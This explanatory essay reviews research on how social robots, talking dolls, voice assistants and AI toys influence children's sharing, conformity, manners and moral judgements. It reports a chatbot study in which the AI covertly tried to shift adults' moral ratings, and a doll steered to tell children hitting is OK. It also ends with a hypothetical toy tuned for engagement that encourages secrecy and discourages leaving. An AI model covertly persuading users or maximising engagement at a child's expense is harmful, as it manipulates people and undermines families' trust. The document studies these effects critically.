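Deciding what counts as abuse is the harder problem. The bear's motion sensor may confuse a blow with a fall from the bed, but hostile speech is much harder to identify, because children shout in play, try out rude words and repeat what others have said to them. If the bear wrongly ignores an insult, the girl misses one small correction, which a parent can supply later, but a mistaken time-out while she is telling it about the boy at school leaves her without a listener when she is upset. A company that wants to use time-outs should therefore use them only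 for hitting at first, and have the bear answer insults with words.

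## What children copy from robots without any reward

If the company removed the bear's praise, stories and silences, so that it only chatted and played, it could still change how the girl behaves. Children copy what others do, go along with what others say, return good treatment and behave better when watched, all without a reward. Researchers have tried experiments like Bandura's with robots in place of people. A bear with a reward policy has these influences too, so if the girl shares more after a month with it, the rewards may not be the reason.

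### Copying a generous robot

Children imitate robots from an early age. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* (2024), a review of work with infants and toddlers, describes experiments in which children aged one to three copied a robot's actions with objects, such as putting a rattle together and shaking it. Toddlers who had interacted more with the robot beforehand were more likely to copy it, but they copied people even more often.

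A child who copies a robot's generosity ends up with less, unlike a toddler who copies a robot shaking a rattle. Peter, Kühne and Barco (2021), in *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?*, tested whether children would copy a robot's generosity. Each of 61 children aged eight to ten took turns with a robot at a game against a computer. After each of the four rounds, the child and the robot could give stickers away. The robot was very generous with some children and much less generous with others. The children with the very generous robot gave away more stickers.

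The robot's influence on whether children gave anything appeared only in the first round, but its influence on how much they gave was clearest in the last. Perhaps most children in both groups were giving something by then, so only the amounts could still differ. A researcher who counted only the givers would have concluded that the robot's influence ended after the first round.

Peter and colleagues compared two robots but had no group of children who played without one, so it is unclear whether the generous robot raised giving or the other robot lowered it. The second possibility matters more for a toy bear, which usually has nothing to give away.

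The very generous robot also made children think that giving was more common among other children. Psychologists call this kind of belief, about what people actually do, a descriptive norm, as distinct from an injunctive norm, which is a belief about what people approve of. A robot's behaviour is poor evidence of what children do, because a programmer chose it, but a child who is new to a game may take any other player as a guide to how people play it.

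The belief that everybody shares could explain the extra stickers without any change in what the children cared about. A girl who shares because she thinks everybody does would lose her reason if she found out that most of her class keep their stickers, while a girl who shares because she wants her brother to have a turn would still have hers.

### When the robot behaves badly

If children simply copied robots, watching one behave badly would make them behave worse. In *When the Recipient is a Social Robot*, Pang and Li (2024) showed some of their 159 five-year-olds a video of a robot behaving well, others a video of it behaving badly, and the rest no video. Each child then played a dictator game, deciding how to split stickers with the robot, which had no say. The children who had seen the robot behave badly gave it fewer stickers than either of the other groups did.

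The children seem to have held the robot's conduct against it, which is closer to judging than to copying. But the result can't rule out imitation, because the stickers went to the robot. A child who had picked up meanness from the video would have given fewer stickers to anyone, including the robot.

In *The Effects of Observing Robotic Ostracism on Children's Prosociality and Basic Needs*, Correia, Neto and colleagues (2024) found that children behaved more kindly, rather than less, after watching robots exclude another child. They showed 52 children aged five to ten a film of a child with two robots, which either left the child out or played with the child as much as with each other. Even the five-year-olds noticed the exclusion. Children who saw it felt less sense of belonging and control than those who saw the friendly version, and they behaved more kindly afterwards. The children still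 wanted to play with the same robots. According to Instituto Superior Técnico, the Lisbon engineering school, the kindness was towards another child and may have been a search for acceptance. If the school's explanation is right, the children became kinder because they felt insecure.

Younger children may be less selective about whom they copy. Misch and Dunham (2021) describe an experiment by Matti Wilks and colleagues in which children watched videos of members of their own group behaving badly and outsiders behaving well. Seven- and eight-year-olds tended to reject the bad example and copy the outsiders. Four- and five-year-olds copied their own group whether its members behaved well or badly. The people in the videos also said that everyone in the group acted that way, which gave the children a descriptive norm as well as an example. A five-year-old may treat a toy that says "you and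 I are a team" like one of those group members.

Preschoolers don't go along with everything, though. In *Preschoolers agree to and enforce prosocial but not selfish sharing norms*, 48 children aged three and five each joined two puppets in deciding how many of their stickers to give to somebody in a photograph. The children agreed to and enforced a rule of sharing when a puppet proposed one, but not a selfish rule. Children may think about fairness when agreeing to a rule for everybody but not when copying one act.

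Habits that children already have can also outweigh a robot's example. In *Do children imitate communication manners of robots?*, Werner reports on a study of 251 children aged 7 to 12 who met Pepper, a humanoid robot that spoke either politely or in a commanding way. Most children answered the commanding robot politely too, according to SWPS University, the Polish university that ran the study. They had spent years learning manners from people, so one rude robot had little effect. A five-year-old has had less practice, and a toy at home can influence her over many meetings.

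### Going along with three robots

Conformity means changing what one says or does to match a group. In informational conformity, a person is unsure and treats other people's answers as evidence. In normative conformity, the person can see that the others are wrong but goes along to be accepted. Solomon Asch studied the normative kind in 1951 by asking male college students which of three lines matched a fourth, after his assistants had all given the same wrong answer. The students went along with the assistants on 32% of these trials, although a quarter of the students never did.

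Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated the test in *Children conform, adults resist*, using three small humanoid robots. Of the 43 children, aged seven to nine, 22 sat at a table with the robots and 21 did the task with only the experimenter present. The robots answered aloud before the child did, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer.

Children scored 87% on their own and 75% with the robots, according to the University of Plymouth's *Robotics research Tony Belpaeme*. Accuracy fell only on the trials that the robots got wrong, so the robots hadn't simply distracted the children. On those trials, 74% of the children's mistakes matched the robots' answer.

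Some of the matches would have happened anyway. Each trial offered two wrong lines, so a child who slipped at random would choose the robots' line about half the time. Suppose that a share *c* of the mistakes came from following the robots and the rest were random slips. Then

*c* + (1 − *c*)/2 = 0.74

and *c* is 0.48. The scores give the same answer by another route. Children made mistakes on 25% of trials with the robots and 13% without them, and the extra 12 points are 48% of the 25. So about half the mistakes probably came from following the robots, which is one or two per child over the 12 trials. The calculation assumes that both wrong lines were equally tempting.

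Sixty adults did the same task. Those who sat with three people giving wrong answers made many more mistakes than those who were alone, but those who sat with the robots did not. So adults, unlike children, apparently don't conform to small robots. The study didn't test children with human playmates, so it can't show whether robots or playmates would influence a child more.

The experiment also leaves open why the children went along with the robots. An adult had introduced the robots and treated them as fellow participants, and Vollmer and colleagues accept that the children may have been deferring to that adult's authority. They also don't know how well the children thought robots could see. A child who believed that robots have excellent eyesight would have been using their answers as information, which would have been sensible.

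Either way, the experiment measured what children said aloud. In Asch's work, people who wrote their answers in private tended to resist the group, which suggests that many of those who conformed in public hadn't changed their minds. The children may likewise have said "B" but still seen that the answer was A. Conformity also dropped sharply in Asch's experiments when one other person dissented. A single bear has no majority behind it, and a little brother who says "no, it isn't" may be enough support for the girl to disagree.

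### A doll that says hitting is OK

*My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a toy could change children's answers about right and wrong and get them to disobey. The toy was My Friend Cayla, a talking doll sold in shops at the time, and a researcher controlled what it said through a phone app.

Forty children aged four to ten first answered five questions alone on a tablet. Two were moral questions about whether it is OK to tease or hit another child. Three were about conventions, such as whether it is OK to take out a toy during snack time. Some children then played noughts and crosses with the doll, and others played with an adult. They answered the questions again, this time after hearing their partner say that each thing was OK. A control group answered twice with no partner.

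Next, a researcher gave 31 of the children a box containing a surprise, asked them not to look inside, and left for up to five minutes. Once a minute the doll or the adult encouraged the child to look.

| Partner | Moral answers changed more than in the control group? | Conventional answers changed more than in the control group? | Average wait before opening the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doll | Yes (p = 0.033) | Not reliably (p = 0.142) | 4 min 58 s |
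| Adult | Not reliably (p = 0.208) | Yes (p = 0.012) | 3 min 51 s |
| Nobody | – | – | 4 min 53 s |

The doll changed some children's answers about teasing and hitting, but it got almost none of them to open the box. Only eight children opened it early, six of them with the adult.

The result for moral answers is fragile. Only 12 children answered with the doll, and each had two moral questions. The median change was zero, so a minority of children probably produced the whole effect. Williams and colleagues compared the doll and the adult separately with the control group, which doesn't establish that the two differed from each other. They also suspect that some children were testing the doll. When the doll, Cayla, said that teasing was OK, a child they call Jamie stared at it and chose "Not OK", then agreed with it on the next three questions. Others treated the doll as a younger child who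 needed correcting. One boy told it that it was being naughty and moved the box out of its reach.

If the effect is real, it fits poorly with the finding that three-year-olds call hitting wrong even when a teacher permits it. But the tablet recorded only "OK" or "Not OK", not the children's reasons, so a child who still thinks hitting hurts could have pressed "OK" to see what the doll would do next.

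The two tasks also differ in subject, since the questions were about hitting and the temptation was to open a box that an adult had forbidden. They differ in risk too, since opening the box could get a child into trouble and pressing a button could not. The doll's failure with the box therefore doesn't prove that children would ignore what it said about hitting when they were angry with a brother. But it is a reason not to assume that children will act as they answer. If a company showed that children who own its bear are more likely to say that sharing is good, that would be poor evidence that they share.

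### Being watched

An observer effect is a change in behaviour that occurs because somebody is watching. Li, Liu and Pang (2025), in *The effect of a social robot on the sharing behavior*, gave stickers to children aged three and five and recorded how many they shared while a person, a robot or nobody watched. The averages were:

| Age | Person watching | Robot watching | Nobody watching |
|---|---|---|---|
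| 3 | 3.11 | 3.59 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 3.93 | 3.11 | 3.30 |

Three-year-olds shared two more stickers in front of a robot than when nobody watched, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. The robot's effect on them was statistically indistinguishable from a person's. Five-year-olds shared about as much in front of the robot as when nobody watched, but even unobserved they gave twice as many stickers as the three-year-olds.

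In a second experiment, Li and colleagues varied whether the robot appeared to have a mind, which they define as the ability to think, decide, know things and respond to others. Three-year-olds shared more in front of the robot that seemed to have one. So the child probably has to think that the robot can notice and respond, not just see that it has eyes.

This may explain why another study got a different result. In *A robot is watching me!*, Okumura, Hattori and colleagues (2023) asked 112 Japanese five-year-olds to divide stickers between themselves and somebody who wasn't there. The children gave more when the robot watching them interacted than when it only paid attention or stayed still. The comparisons also differed, since Li and colleagues compared a robot with no observer rather than with another robot. Either way, a bear that answers questions and remembers the girl's name resembles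 the interactive robot.

The effect may not disappear once a child understands that the robot is a machine, because a child can evidently know that somebody built it and still think that it has thoughts about her. When Li and colleagues asked children about the robot, five-year-olds scored much higher than three-year-olds on recognising that it was artificial (1.52 compared with 0.62), but the two ages credited it with psychological abilities to about the same degree (1.22 and 1.15).

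Children who share only when someone is watching are just complying. The five-year-olds' greater generosity when nobody was watching must have come from something other than the robot, such as two more years spent with other people.

The observer effect also complicates any trial of the bear. If researchers gave one group of families a bear that praises sharing and another group no bear, children in the first group might share more just because something seemed to be listening. To control for this, the second group would need a bear that chats equally well but never mentions sharing.

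### Returning good treatment

Reciprocity means treating others as they have treated you. In *Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age*, Leisten, Heyselaar and colleagues (2025) studied it in 147 children aged 5 to 12 with a repeated ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide something, and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, neither gets anything. The players take turns proposing, so each can answer a fair or unfair offer in kind. Children reciprocated with a robot much as they did with another child. With both partners, children aged 8 to 10 reciprocated less than younger or older ones.

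We can therefore expect a child to show some fairness to a robot that is fair to them, but this is an exchange, like sharing in return for a story. If a girl is fair to a bear that treats her fairly, that doesn't show that she would be fair to a brother who grabbed the crayons yesterday.

People also treat others according to how those others have treated third parties, which researchers call indirect reciprocity. Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025) looked for it in children aged eight to ten in *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*. Each child watched a robot play a game with another child, whom the researchers had secretly told to cooperate. The robot either cooperated too or kept its LEGO bricks. The watching child then played with the robot. A child who stayed out kept three bricks, while one who cooperated got five if the robot also cooperated and none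 if it didn't. All the children's bricks went towards building a team tower.

Of the 58 children who had seen the robot cooperate, 81% cooperated with it, compared with 36% of the 58 who had seen it keep its bricks. Neto and colleagues conclude that children give robots a reputation and act on it.

The children may only have been predicting what the robot would do. If *r* is the chance that the robot will cooperate, a child who cooperates gets 5*r* bricks on average, which is more than the three she could keep if *r* is above 0.6. A child who wanted the tallest possible tower, and had no wish to reward a kind robot or punish a selfish one, would therefore still cooperate after a good example and stay out after a bad one. The game shows that children notice how a robot treats other people and use what they see, but not whether they act out of trust or gratitude.

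Neto and colleagues then asked what a robot would learn from such children. They put the two percentages into simulations of three simple learning programs, which try different actions and come to favour those that bring more reward. With the rewards used in the children's game, two of the three learned to cooperate most of the time. The third cooperated reliably only when cooperation brought a larger benefit. Children who trust only a cooperative machine could therefore train it to cooperate, provided that its designers base its reward on the bricks it earns and not on something like hours of play.

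### Adults who argue with a chatbot

The best evidence that a machine can shift moral opinions for more than a few minutes comes from adults. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people (average age 22.8) to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Participants discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four with one that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above five, and for strictness if they had rated it below five.

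When the chatbot urged people to be stricter, their average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 about two weeks later. When it urged leniency, the average among the 47 people who came back fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of the other scenarios stayed about the same. The chatbot had an inconsistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer, and by the overall measure this effect had disappeared after two weeks.

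The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. This is a weakness in the design, because extreme ratings tend to move that way when people rate the same thing again, even if nobody has argued with them. The control scenarios don't fully deal with this, since their ratings started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that exclude this explanation, but a version in which the chatbot pushed some high ratings higher would test it more directly.

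This doesn't show that a talking bear could do the same to a five-year-old. The participants spoke to the chatbot but read its replies, and they could follow an argument about a manager and a relative. A young child might be easier to sway because her opinions are less settled, or harder because she can't follow the argument, and any change in her views might last only a few days. In Vollmer and colleagues' experiment, adults resisted the same robots that children followed, so it is unsafe to assume that findings from one age group apply to another. The chatbot also had instructions to argue for a particular view, whereas a bear that praises sharing gives no argument. A change in moral ratings may not mean a change in behavior either, since Cayla influenced children's answers but not what they did with the box.

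### A bear that praises sharing and never shares

In 1975, Rushton tested whether children follow what an adult says about generosity or what the adult does. According to Hot Air's *Raising a moral child* (2014), he gave 140 children tokens for winning a game and let them donate some to a child in poverty. The children first watched an adult play generously or selfishly and then recommend giving, recommend taking, or recommend neither. Children who watched a selfish adult gave less, and what that adult recommended made little difference.

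Research in homes gives almost the reverse result. *Raising Charitable Children* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used surveys that followed the same American children over several years, and estimates that talking to children about giving to charity raises the probability that they give by at least 13 percentage points. It found no evidence that parents' own giving made a difference, except among girls who were not African American. These estimates depend on assumptions about how parents respond as their children change, and the laboratory experiments on example are unusually consistent. The results may differ because children in a laboratory see the adult give, while parents often donate when their children aren't looking.

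The girl's bear praises her for giving things away, but it has never given anything up itself. Its stories are the one thing it has that she wants, and she sees it use the long ones to reward good behaviour. If she copies what the bear does instead of what it recommends, she may start making her brother earn his turns with the crayons.

Suppose a toy bear told a girl stories only when she shared. If researchers took the bear away after a month and she shared less than before it came, the result would be hard to interpret. The overjustification effect would explain the drop, because she had come to share for the stories. Imitation would also explain it, because she had spent a month with a companion that gave only in exchange for something. None of the robot experiments described here varied both the reward and the example the robot set.

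Researchers could separate the effect of the reward from that of the bear's example by testing four versions of the bear, each of which starts the day with some stickers of its own. Two versions would reward sharing and two would not. In each pair, one bear would ask the child to give the bear's stickers to a sibling, and the other would keep them. If children with rewarding bears later shared less than the other children whatever the bear did with its stickers, the reward would be the cause. If they shared less only when the bear had kept its stickers, the company could leave the praise unchanged and program the bear to give something away.

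## Whether habits formed with machines carry over to people

A learned behaviour transfers when it appears with new partners, in new tasks or in new places. Suppose a girl learns to say "please" when she asks a toy bear for a story. She transfers the habit across partners if she says it to her grandmother, across tasks if she says it when she wants help with a shoe, and across places if she says it at school. A habit can also last without transferring. The boys whom Rushton and Teachman praised for generosity still gave more two weeks later, but only in the same game.

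Some of the bear's lessons have to carry over further than others. When it praises the girl for giving her brother a turn with the crayons, she is already practising on a person, so she only has to keep sharing when the bear isn't there. But if the bear goes quiet after she insults it, she is practising on a machine, and her parents gain little unless she also becomes less rude to people.

A convincing test of that second kind of transfer would have the child deal with a person while the machine is out of the room, since some young children share more when a robot seems to be watching. The test would come after a delay, because a child may repeat what she heard a few minutes earlier. It would also need a control group of similar children who had not used the machine, because manners change anyway as children grow and adults correct them. Shelly's designers ran no such test.

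### Machines that want to hear "please"

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant obey curt commands, and some parents feared that children who gave them orders all day would start ordering people about. In 2018 both companies responded with optional features. Amazon's Magic Word and Google's Pretty Please acknowledge good manners, according to Nautilus' *Don’t Worry If Your Kids Aren’t Polite to Alexa* (2022). *Happy Robot*, an article on the trade site Voicebot, reports that a user of Google's version who says "please" when setting a timer hears "Thanks for asking so nicely" before the timer starts.

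A designer could have the machine refuse requests until the child says "please". The Next Web's *Google Assistant puts an end to impolite queries with ‘Pretty Please’ feature* (2018) described Google's feature this way when the company announced it. *Excuse Me, Robot* (2020), by Williams, Grollman and colleagues, reports that Amazon first developed a mode in which requests failed without "please", then switched to praise after hearing that refusing would probably backfire.

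A speaker that only thanks the child for saying "please" plays her song either way, so only the thanks depend on the word. A speaker that refuses to play the song without "please" raises ΔP for the song, the difference the word makes to her chance of getting it, from zero to one. The child should therefore say "please" more often to the refusing speaker while it is switched on. But she may learn the word as a password that makes the speaker work. Parents who ask "What's the magic word?" run the same risk, though they can also explain why people like to be asked.

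In *If You Ask Nicely*, Lange, Spliethöver and colleagues (2018) tested rebukes on 20 adults, using a fictional assistant, Eliza, that rejected impolite requests. Most complied and said "please" significantly more often. Afterwards, many denied that Eliza was entitled to politeness and criticised its attitude. In Grusec and Goodnow's terms, they had understood the message without accepting it. A five-year-old may accept such a demand more readily, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that people who comply with a machine have changed their minds about manners.

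Williams and colleagues (not the team that tested the Cayla doll) doubt that encouraging people to say "please" to machines is the right way to promote politeness. At the start of a command, as in "Alexa, please play my song", the word tends to go with less polite speech, because what follows is still an order. They instead tested the wakeword, the phrase that gets a voice machine's attention. Thirty university students each gave four food orders to the humanoid robot Pepper in a pretend restaurant. Half had to begin with "Hey, Pepper" and half with "Excuse me, Pepper". Those who said "Excuse me" averaged 3.73 indirect requests, such as "Could you bring me a cheeseburger?", compared with 2.33 in the other group. The data were about two and a half times as likely if the wakeword had an effect as if it had none, which counts as weak evidence. The two groups said "please" about equally often.

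"Excuse me" probably works because a question naturally follows it, so the effect may vanish when the speaker starts some other way. The students also told a member of the research team where to put each dish, so their manners could have carried over to a person. But Williams and colleagues analysed only what the students said to the robot, and named carry-over to people as the most important thing to study next.

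Nathan Burton and James Gaskin expected that people who ordered voice assistants about would be ruder to other people. They surveyed and observed 274 adults and found no such effect, according to BYU's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019). They still think the result would be different for children, because adults' habits are largely set.

### A made-up word that reached parents

*Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing transfer in children. The study used an invented word, "bungo", which partly substitutes for a control group because any child who said it must have learned it in the experiment.

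A hidden researcher controlled a character on a tablet. The character told each of 22 children aged five to ten that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that "bungo" would remind it to speed up. All the children learned to use the word, 14 of them without a reminder. A second character, the child's parent and an unfamiliar researcher then slowed their speech in turn, without mentioning the word. Parents slowed their speech again at home, usually within a day.

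| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second character on the tablet | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| A parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| An unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| A parent, at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Children said "bungo" matter-of-factly to the characters, but 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent in the laboratory turned it into a game. One girl beamed at her mother, told her that she wasn't a robot, and then tried "Bungo?" Many parents called it an inside joke. Most children sat patiently through the researcher's slow questions, though some smirked or caught their parent's eye.

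Children did carry a word over from a machine to people, and some families still used it at home after the session. But the children seem to have understood fairly well where the word belonged. The parents were also imitating the machine, which must have reminded the children of its word more than ordinary dinner conversation would. The researcher always came after the parent, so some children may have tired of the game by then. The results from home rely on parents' reports.

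### Is the worry about manners overstated?

Jordan Shapiro, who teaches at Temple University and writes about children and technology, told Nautilus that children are capable of "code switching", or changing how they speak to suit the listener. He regards voice assistants as another medium, like television, which nobody expects to teach manners. He worries more about privacy, and doesn't want his children to think they have to say "please" to a surveillance system. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who worked on the "bungo" study, also thinks parents have bigger things to consider. In the University of Michigan's *Will Alexa ruin your kids?*, she points to how children take in information and build knowledge.

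Anmol Arora, an academic physician at Cambridge, is more concerned. He told Nautilus that a person would usually remind a child who forgot to say "please", but a smart speaker can't be relied on to do so. In an opinion piece he co-wrote for a medical journal, he warned of possible long-term consequences for empathy and compassion, as Kinfolk's *How to Talk to AI* reports. The piece did not measure these effects. Alexis Hiniker, who led the "bungo" study, told GeekWire that assistants might still influence children's habits in subtle ways.

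The "bungo" results support Shapiro's view for habits that are easy to notice. Children could avoid using the word with a stranger because they knew it was odd, but a child who has slowly picked up a commanding tone may not notice it and so wouldn't know to stop. Arora's point is about lost practice, which the experiment didn't measure. How much practice a child loses depends on what the smart speaker replaces. A girl who asks it for songs while her father cooks, then eats with her family, still gets plenty of reminders to be polite.

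### Robots in therapy for autistic children

The best evidence that practice with a robot can change how children behave with people comes from therapy for autistic children. Much of it concerns joint attention, which means attending to the same thing as another person, for example by following their gaze to a picture.

For *Improving social skills in children with ASD* (2018), Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues put a robot for a month in the homes of 12 autistic children aged 6 to 12. Each child was meant to spend half an hour a day with a caregiver and the robot, an early version of the table-top Jibo. They played touchscreen games about what story characters felt, what another player could see, and how to put things in order. The robot looked at the child, then the screen, then the caregiver, to encourage the child to look at the caregiver too.

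The researchers then tested the children without the robot. An adult played with each child and slipped in six prompts, which checked, among other things, whether the child followed the adult's gaze and responded to a greeting. For the nine children included in this analysis, the average scores were:

| When | Joint attention score |
|---|---|
| A month before the robot arrived | 16.89 |
| The robot's first day | 15.67 |
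| The robot's last day | 20.89 |
| A month after the robot left | 18.22 |

The rise during the robot's stay was statistically significant. A month later about half of it had gone, and the remainder could have been due to chance.

This study tested the children with a human partner, without the robot, and after a delay, but it had no control group. Scores did not rise in the month before the robot arrived, which partly makes up for the lack of one, but the children may have improved by repeating the test. A caregiver also took part in every session. The children averaged 23 sessions, so they spent more than ten hours playing attentively with an adult who knew them, which might have helped even without a robot.

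*Comparing the effectiveness of robot-based to human-based intervention in improving joint attention* describes an experiment by Kumazaki and colleagues with CommU, the robot that praised toddlers in Ishibashi's study. Autistic children followed the robot's gaze better than a person's, and after five minutes with it they did better with a person too. However, the test came right after the practice, and the paper describes the findings of six such studies as mixed.

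*Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger trials in which outcomes were equivalent to those of standard treatment. In the first, 69 children had 12 sessions in a clinic. In the second, another 63 had five sessions with a simpler set-up meant for schools and homes. *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children* (Hedrih, 2025) reports a study in which children improved more with robots than with a human therapist.

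In *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot dog-assisted therapy*, Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen (2025) assigned 65 children with autism or Down syndrome to a live dog, a robot dog or no treatment. According to *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*, a 2026 review, the live dog produced the largest gains in emotional attunement, though some children responded strongly to the robot.

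Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, pooled five randomised trials that measured social and communication skills and found an average benefit of 0.45 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.42, so the data are compatible with anything from moderate harm to a very large benefit. Kim and Jeon rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. The trials in their review date from 2015 to 2024, so they don't include David's, which would probably have made the estimate more precise.

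### When a ball worked better

A robot that children like can also compete with the people around it. Kostrubiec and Kruck (2020), in *Collaborative Research Project*, tested a rolling, smiling robot ball that lit up and spun as a reward. They enrolled 20 autistic children with severe intellectual disabilities at special-needs centres in France. Educators taught the children to ask for things and take turns, sometimes with the robot and sometimes with an ordinary ball. Only eight completed the lessons.

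Those eight reacted more positively to the robot's lights and movements than to the educators' praise. But they showed more social behaviour towards people, such as pointing, smiling and sharing a gaze, when they played with the ordinary ball. They looked at the robot far more than at the educator, but divided their attention more evenly between the ball and the educator. The educators still liked the robot, and 87% wanted to keep using it.

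This result is easy to overstate because the study included so few children. But it shows why a strong reward may be a poor way to teach behaviour towards people, since the child may attend to whatever gives the reward. Scassellati's robot may have avoided this by directing the child's gaze to the caregiver. A bear that lights up when a girl shares a crayon with her brother draws her attention to the bear just as he takes the crayon.

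The therapy results may not apply to other children. Autistic children generally look longer at robots than at people, according to *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot*, a 2024 review. A robot may therefore be an easier partner for some of them, whereas many other children already find people at least as interesting. In Scassellati's study, the children with lower non-verbal ability gained most, apparently because they had more room to improve. The therapies also teach skills, such as following a gaze, that a child has good reason to use with people because they help in understanding them. But a child who knows how to share may still not want to.

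### Do children class machines with people?

Habits carry over most readily between things that seem alike, so whether a habit formed with a machine carries over to people should depend partly on what kind of thing the child thinks the machine is. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom studied this in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, with 415 children across three experiments. In one, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard about a boy who pushed Drew to the ground and called him a mean name. Depending on the version, Drew was another boy, a robot or a toy bear. The children answered on a scale from 0 to 3.

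| Average rating | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much Drew was hurt | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| How much trouble the culprit should get into | 2.58 | 2.43 | 1.56 |
| How far Drew can feel things such as fear and happiness | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |

Adults who heard the same stories rated the robot's hurt at only 0.76 and the bear's at 0.86. In the other two experiments, with children aged 5 to 10, older children were closer to the adults' view. They credited robots with less feeling and thought it more acceptable to mistreat them. The less a child thought Drew could feel, the more acceptable that child tended to find the mistreatment.

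The youngest children's answers may exaggerate what they believe. When each child had four tokens to keep or give away, the amounts given to a child, a robot and a toy bear did not differ reliably, and even a rock got some. Reinecke and colleagues say that some children may have been pretending, and that the experimenter watching them could have made them more generous.

*When it is ok to give the Robot Less (2023)* found a similar trend in ideas about fairness. Its 273 children, aged four to nine, heard about a robot or a child who received less than another child. They thought this was fairer when it happened to the robot. In the second of its two experiments, children also expected a robot to be less upset than a child, and this gap widened with age.

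Five-year-olds can give more weight to whether a character behaves well than to whether it is human. In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, children aged five and six saw a vehicle heading for characters who had behaved well or badly, and could divert it towards others. They diverted it at least 97% of the time when this saved well-behaved characters, whether those were humans or robots. But each scene contained only humans or only robots, so children might still save a well-behaved person before a well-behaved robot.

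A talking bear is both a toy bear and a robot. A five-year-old may well think it feels more than the silent bear in Reinecke's stories does, especially if it says it's sad.

### Does cruelty to robots breed cruelty to people?

Immanuel Kant argued that people should not be cruel to animals, because it hardens them towards other people. Kate Darling, a researcher at MIT, has applied similar reasoning to robots that seem alive. The argument makes three claims about a child who abuses a robot:

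- What the child is doing is cruel.
- Doing it repeatedly makes the child crueller.
- That cruelty extends to people.

Whether the child is being cruel depends on what she thinks she is doing. If she believes the robot is suffering, as half of the children who abused the one in Osaka did, and continues because it is suffering or because she doesn't care, "cruel" seems a fair word. The word fits less well if she is drumming on Shelly's shell for fun, or is too young to know that hitting it is wrong. An older child who is certain that a robot feels nothing may be destructive without being cruel.

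Research on anger gives some support to the claim that repetition makes a child crueller. In a 2002 study by Brad Bushman, students who had been insulted hit a punching bag. Those who thought about the person who had insulted them while they hit it ended up angrier and more aggressive than students who had sat quietly. This suggests that hitting an object doesn't relieve anger, though people often suppose it does. But these students had a real person in mind, and brooding about that person may have made them angrier, so the finding may not apply to a child who kicks a robot to see what it will do.

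The claim that these habits carry over to people is the weakest part of the argument. Violent video games offer the closest large body of evidence, since players also attack things that can't suffer. In 2018, Anna Prescott and colleagues pooled 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people, and found that those who played violent games became slightly more physically aggressive over time. A year later, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein found no link with aggression in about 1,000 British teenagers. Any effect is therefore probably small on average. Robots might have a larger effect because a child can physically hit them, but a study would have to account for children who were already rough and probably hit both robots and people.

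The argument also loses force as children grow up. A girl who thinks her bear can suffer is more likely to be acting cruelly when she hits it, and more likely to see her brother as the same kind of victim. Once she sees the bear as a machine, both claims become doubtful. The argument therefore supports stepping in when a young child keeps doing something she believes is hurtful. A parent can do that by talking to her about people and animals, whether or not the bear punishes her.

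### Protection that also blocks good lessons

A child who sharply separates machines from people is less likely to start barking orders at her family because she does so with a smart speaker. Courtesy she learns from a toy bear may not carry over to people either. Hiniker and colleagues recommend that designers make the difference between machines and people obvious, for example by giving a machine a robotic voice. They also suggest using machines to teach helpful ways of talking, such as naming one's feelings or asking what somebody meant.

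These recommendations conflict if the child has to apply the lesson to people on her own, because she has less reason to try when the machine is more obviously a machine. They are compatible if a parent starts using the lesson with her, as parents did when "bungo" became a family joke, because she then practises with a person almost from the start.

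## What AI toys now on sale reward in practice

Carrying a lesson over from a machine to people helps a child only if the lesson is good. The invented bear praises sharing because its designer wrote that rule, but parents who buy a real toy rarely see its rules. They can read what the company says about the toy and watch how it responds to their child.

### Three aims for one toy

A toy's stated aim is what the company tells parents it is for, such as teaching kindness or helping a child learn. Its measured aim is the number the company tracks and tries to raise, such as minutes of use or retention (the share of families still using the toy after a month or so). The behaviour the toy rewards is whatever a child does more often because of how the toy responds.

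A team developing an AI toy may sincerely want children to be kind but still judge each new version by how many minutes children use it, because servers record usage time automatically and nobody has a good way to measure kindness.

Suppose the bear's company tunes it for engagement by keeping the replies that lead to the most talk over the next day. The extra minutes in the table are invented.

| What the girl does | A reply that serves kindness | The reply that adds most talk |
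|---|---|---|
| Gives her brother the red crayon and starts drawing with him | Brief praise, then quiet | "Come and tell me all about it!" (3 minutes) |
| Complains that her brother is mean | A question about how he feels | "What else did he do?" (6 minutes) |
| Tells the bear a secret | A suggestion that she tell her mother too | "You can always tell me anything." (5 minutes) |
| Says she is going outside | "Have fun!" | "Oh no, already?" (4 minutes) |
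| Comes back after school | "Hello!" | An excited greeting and a prize (5 minutes) |

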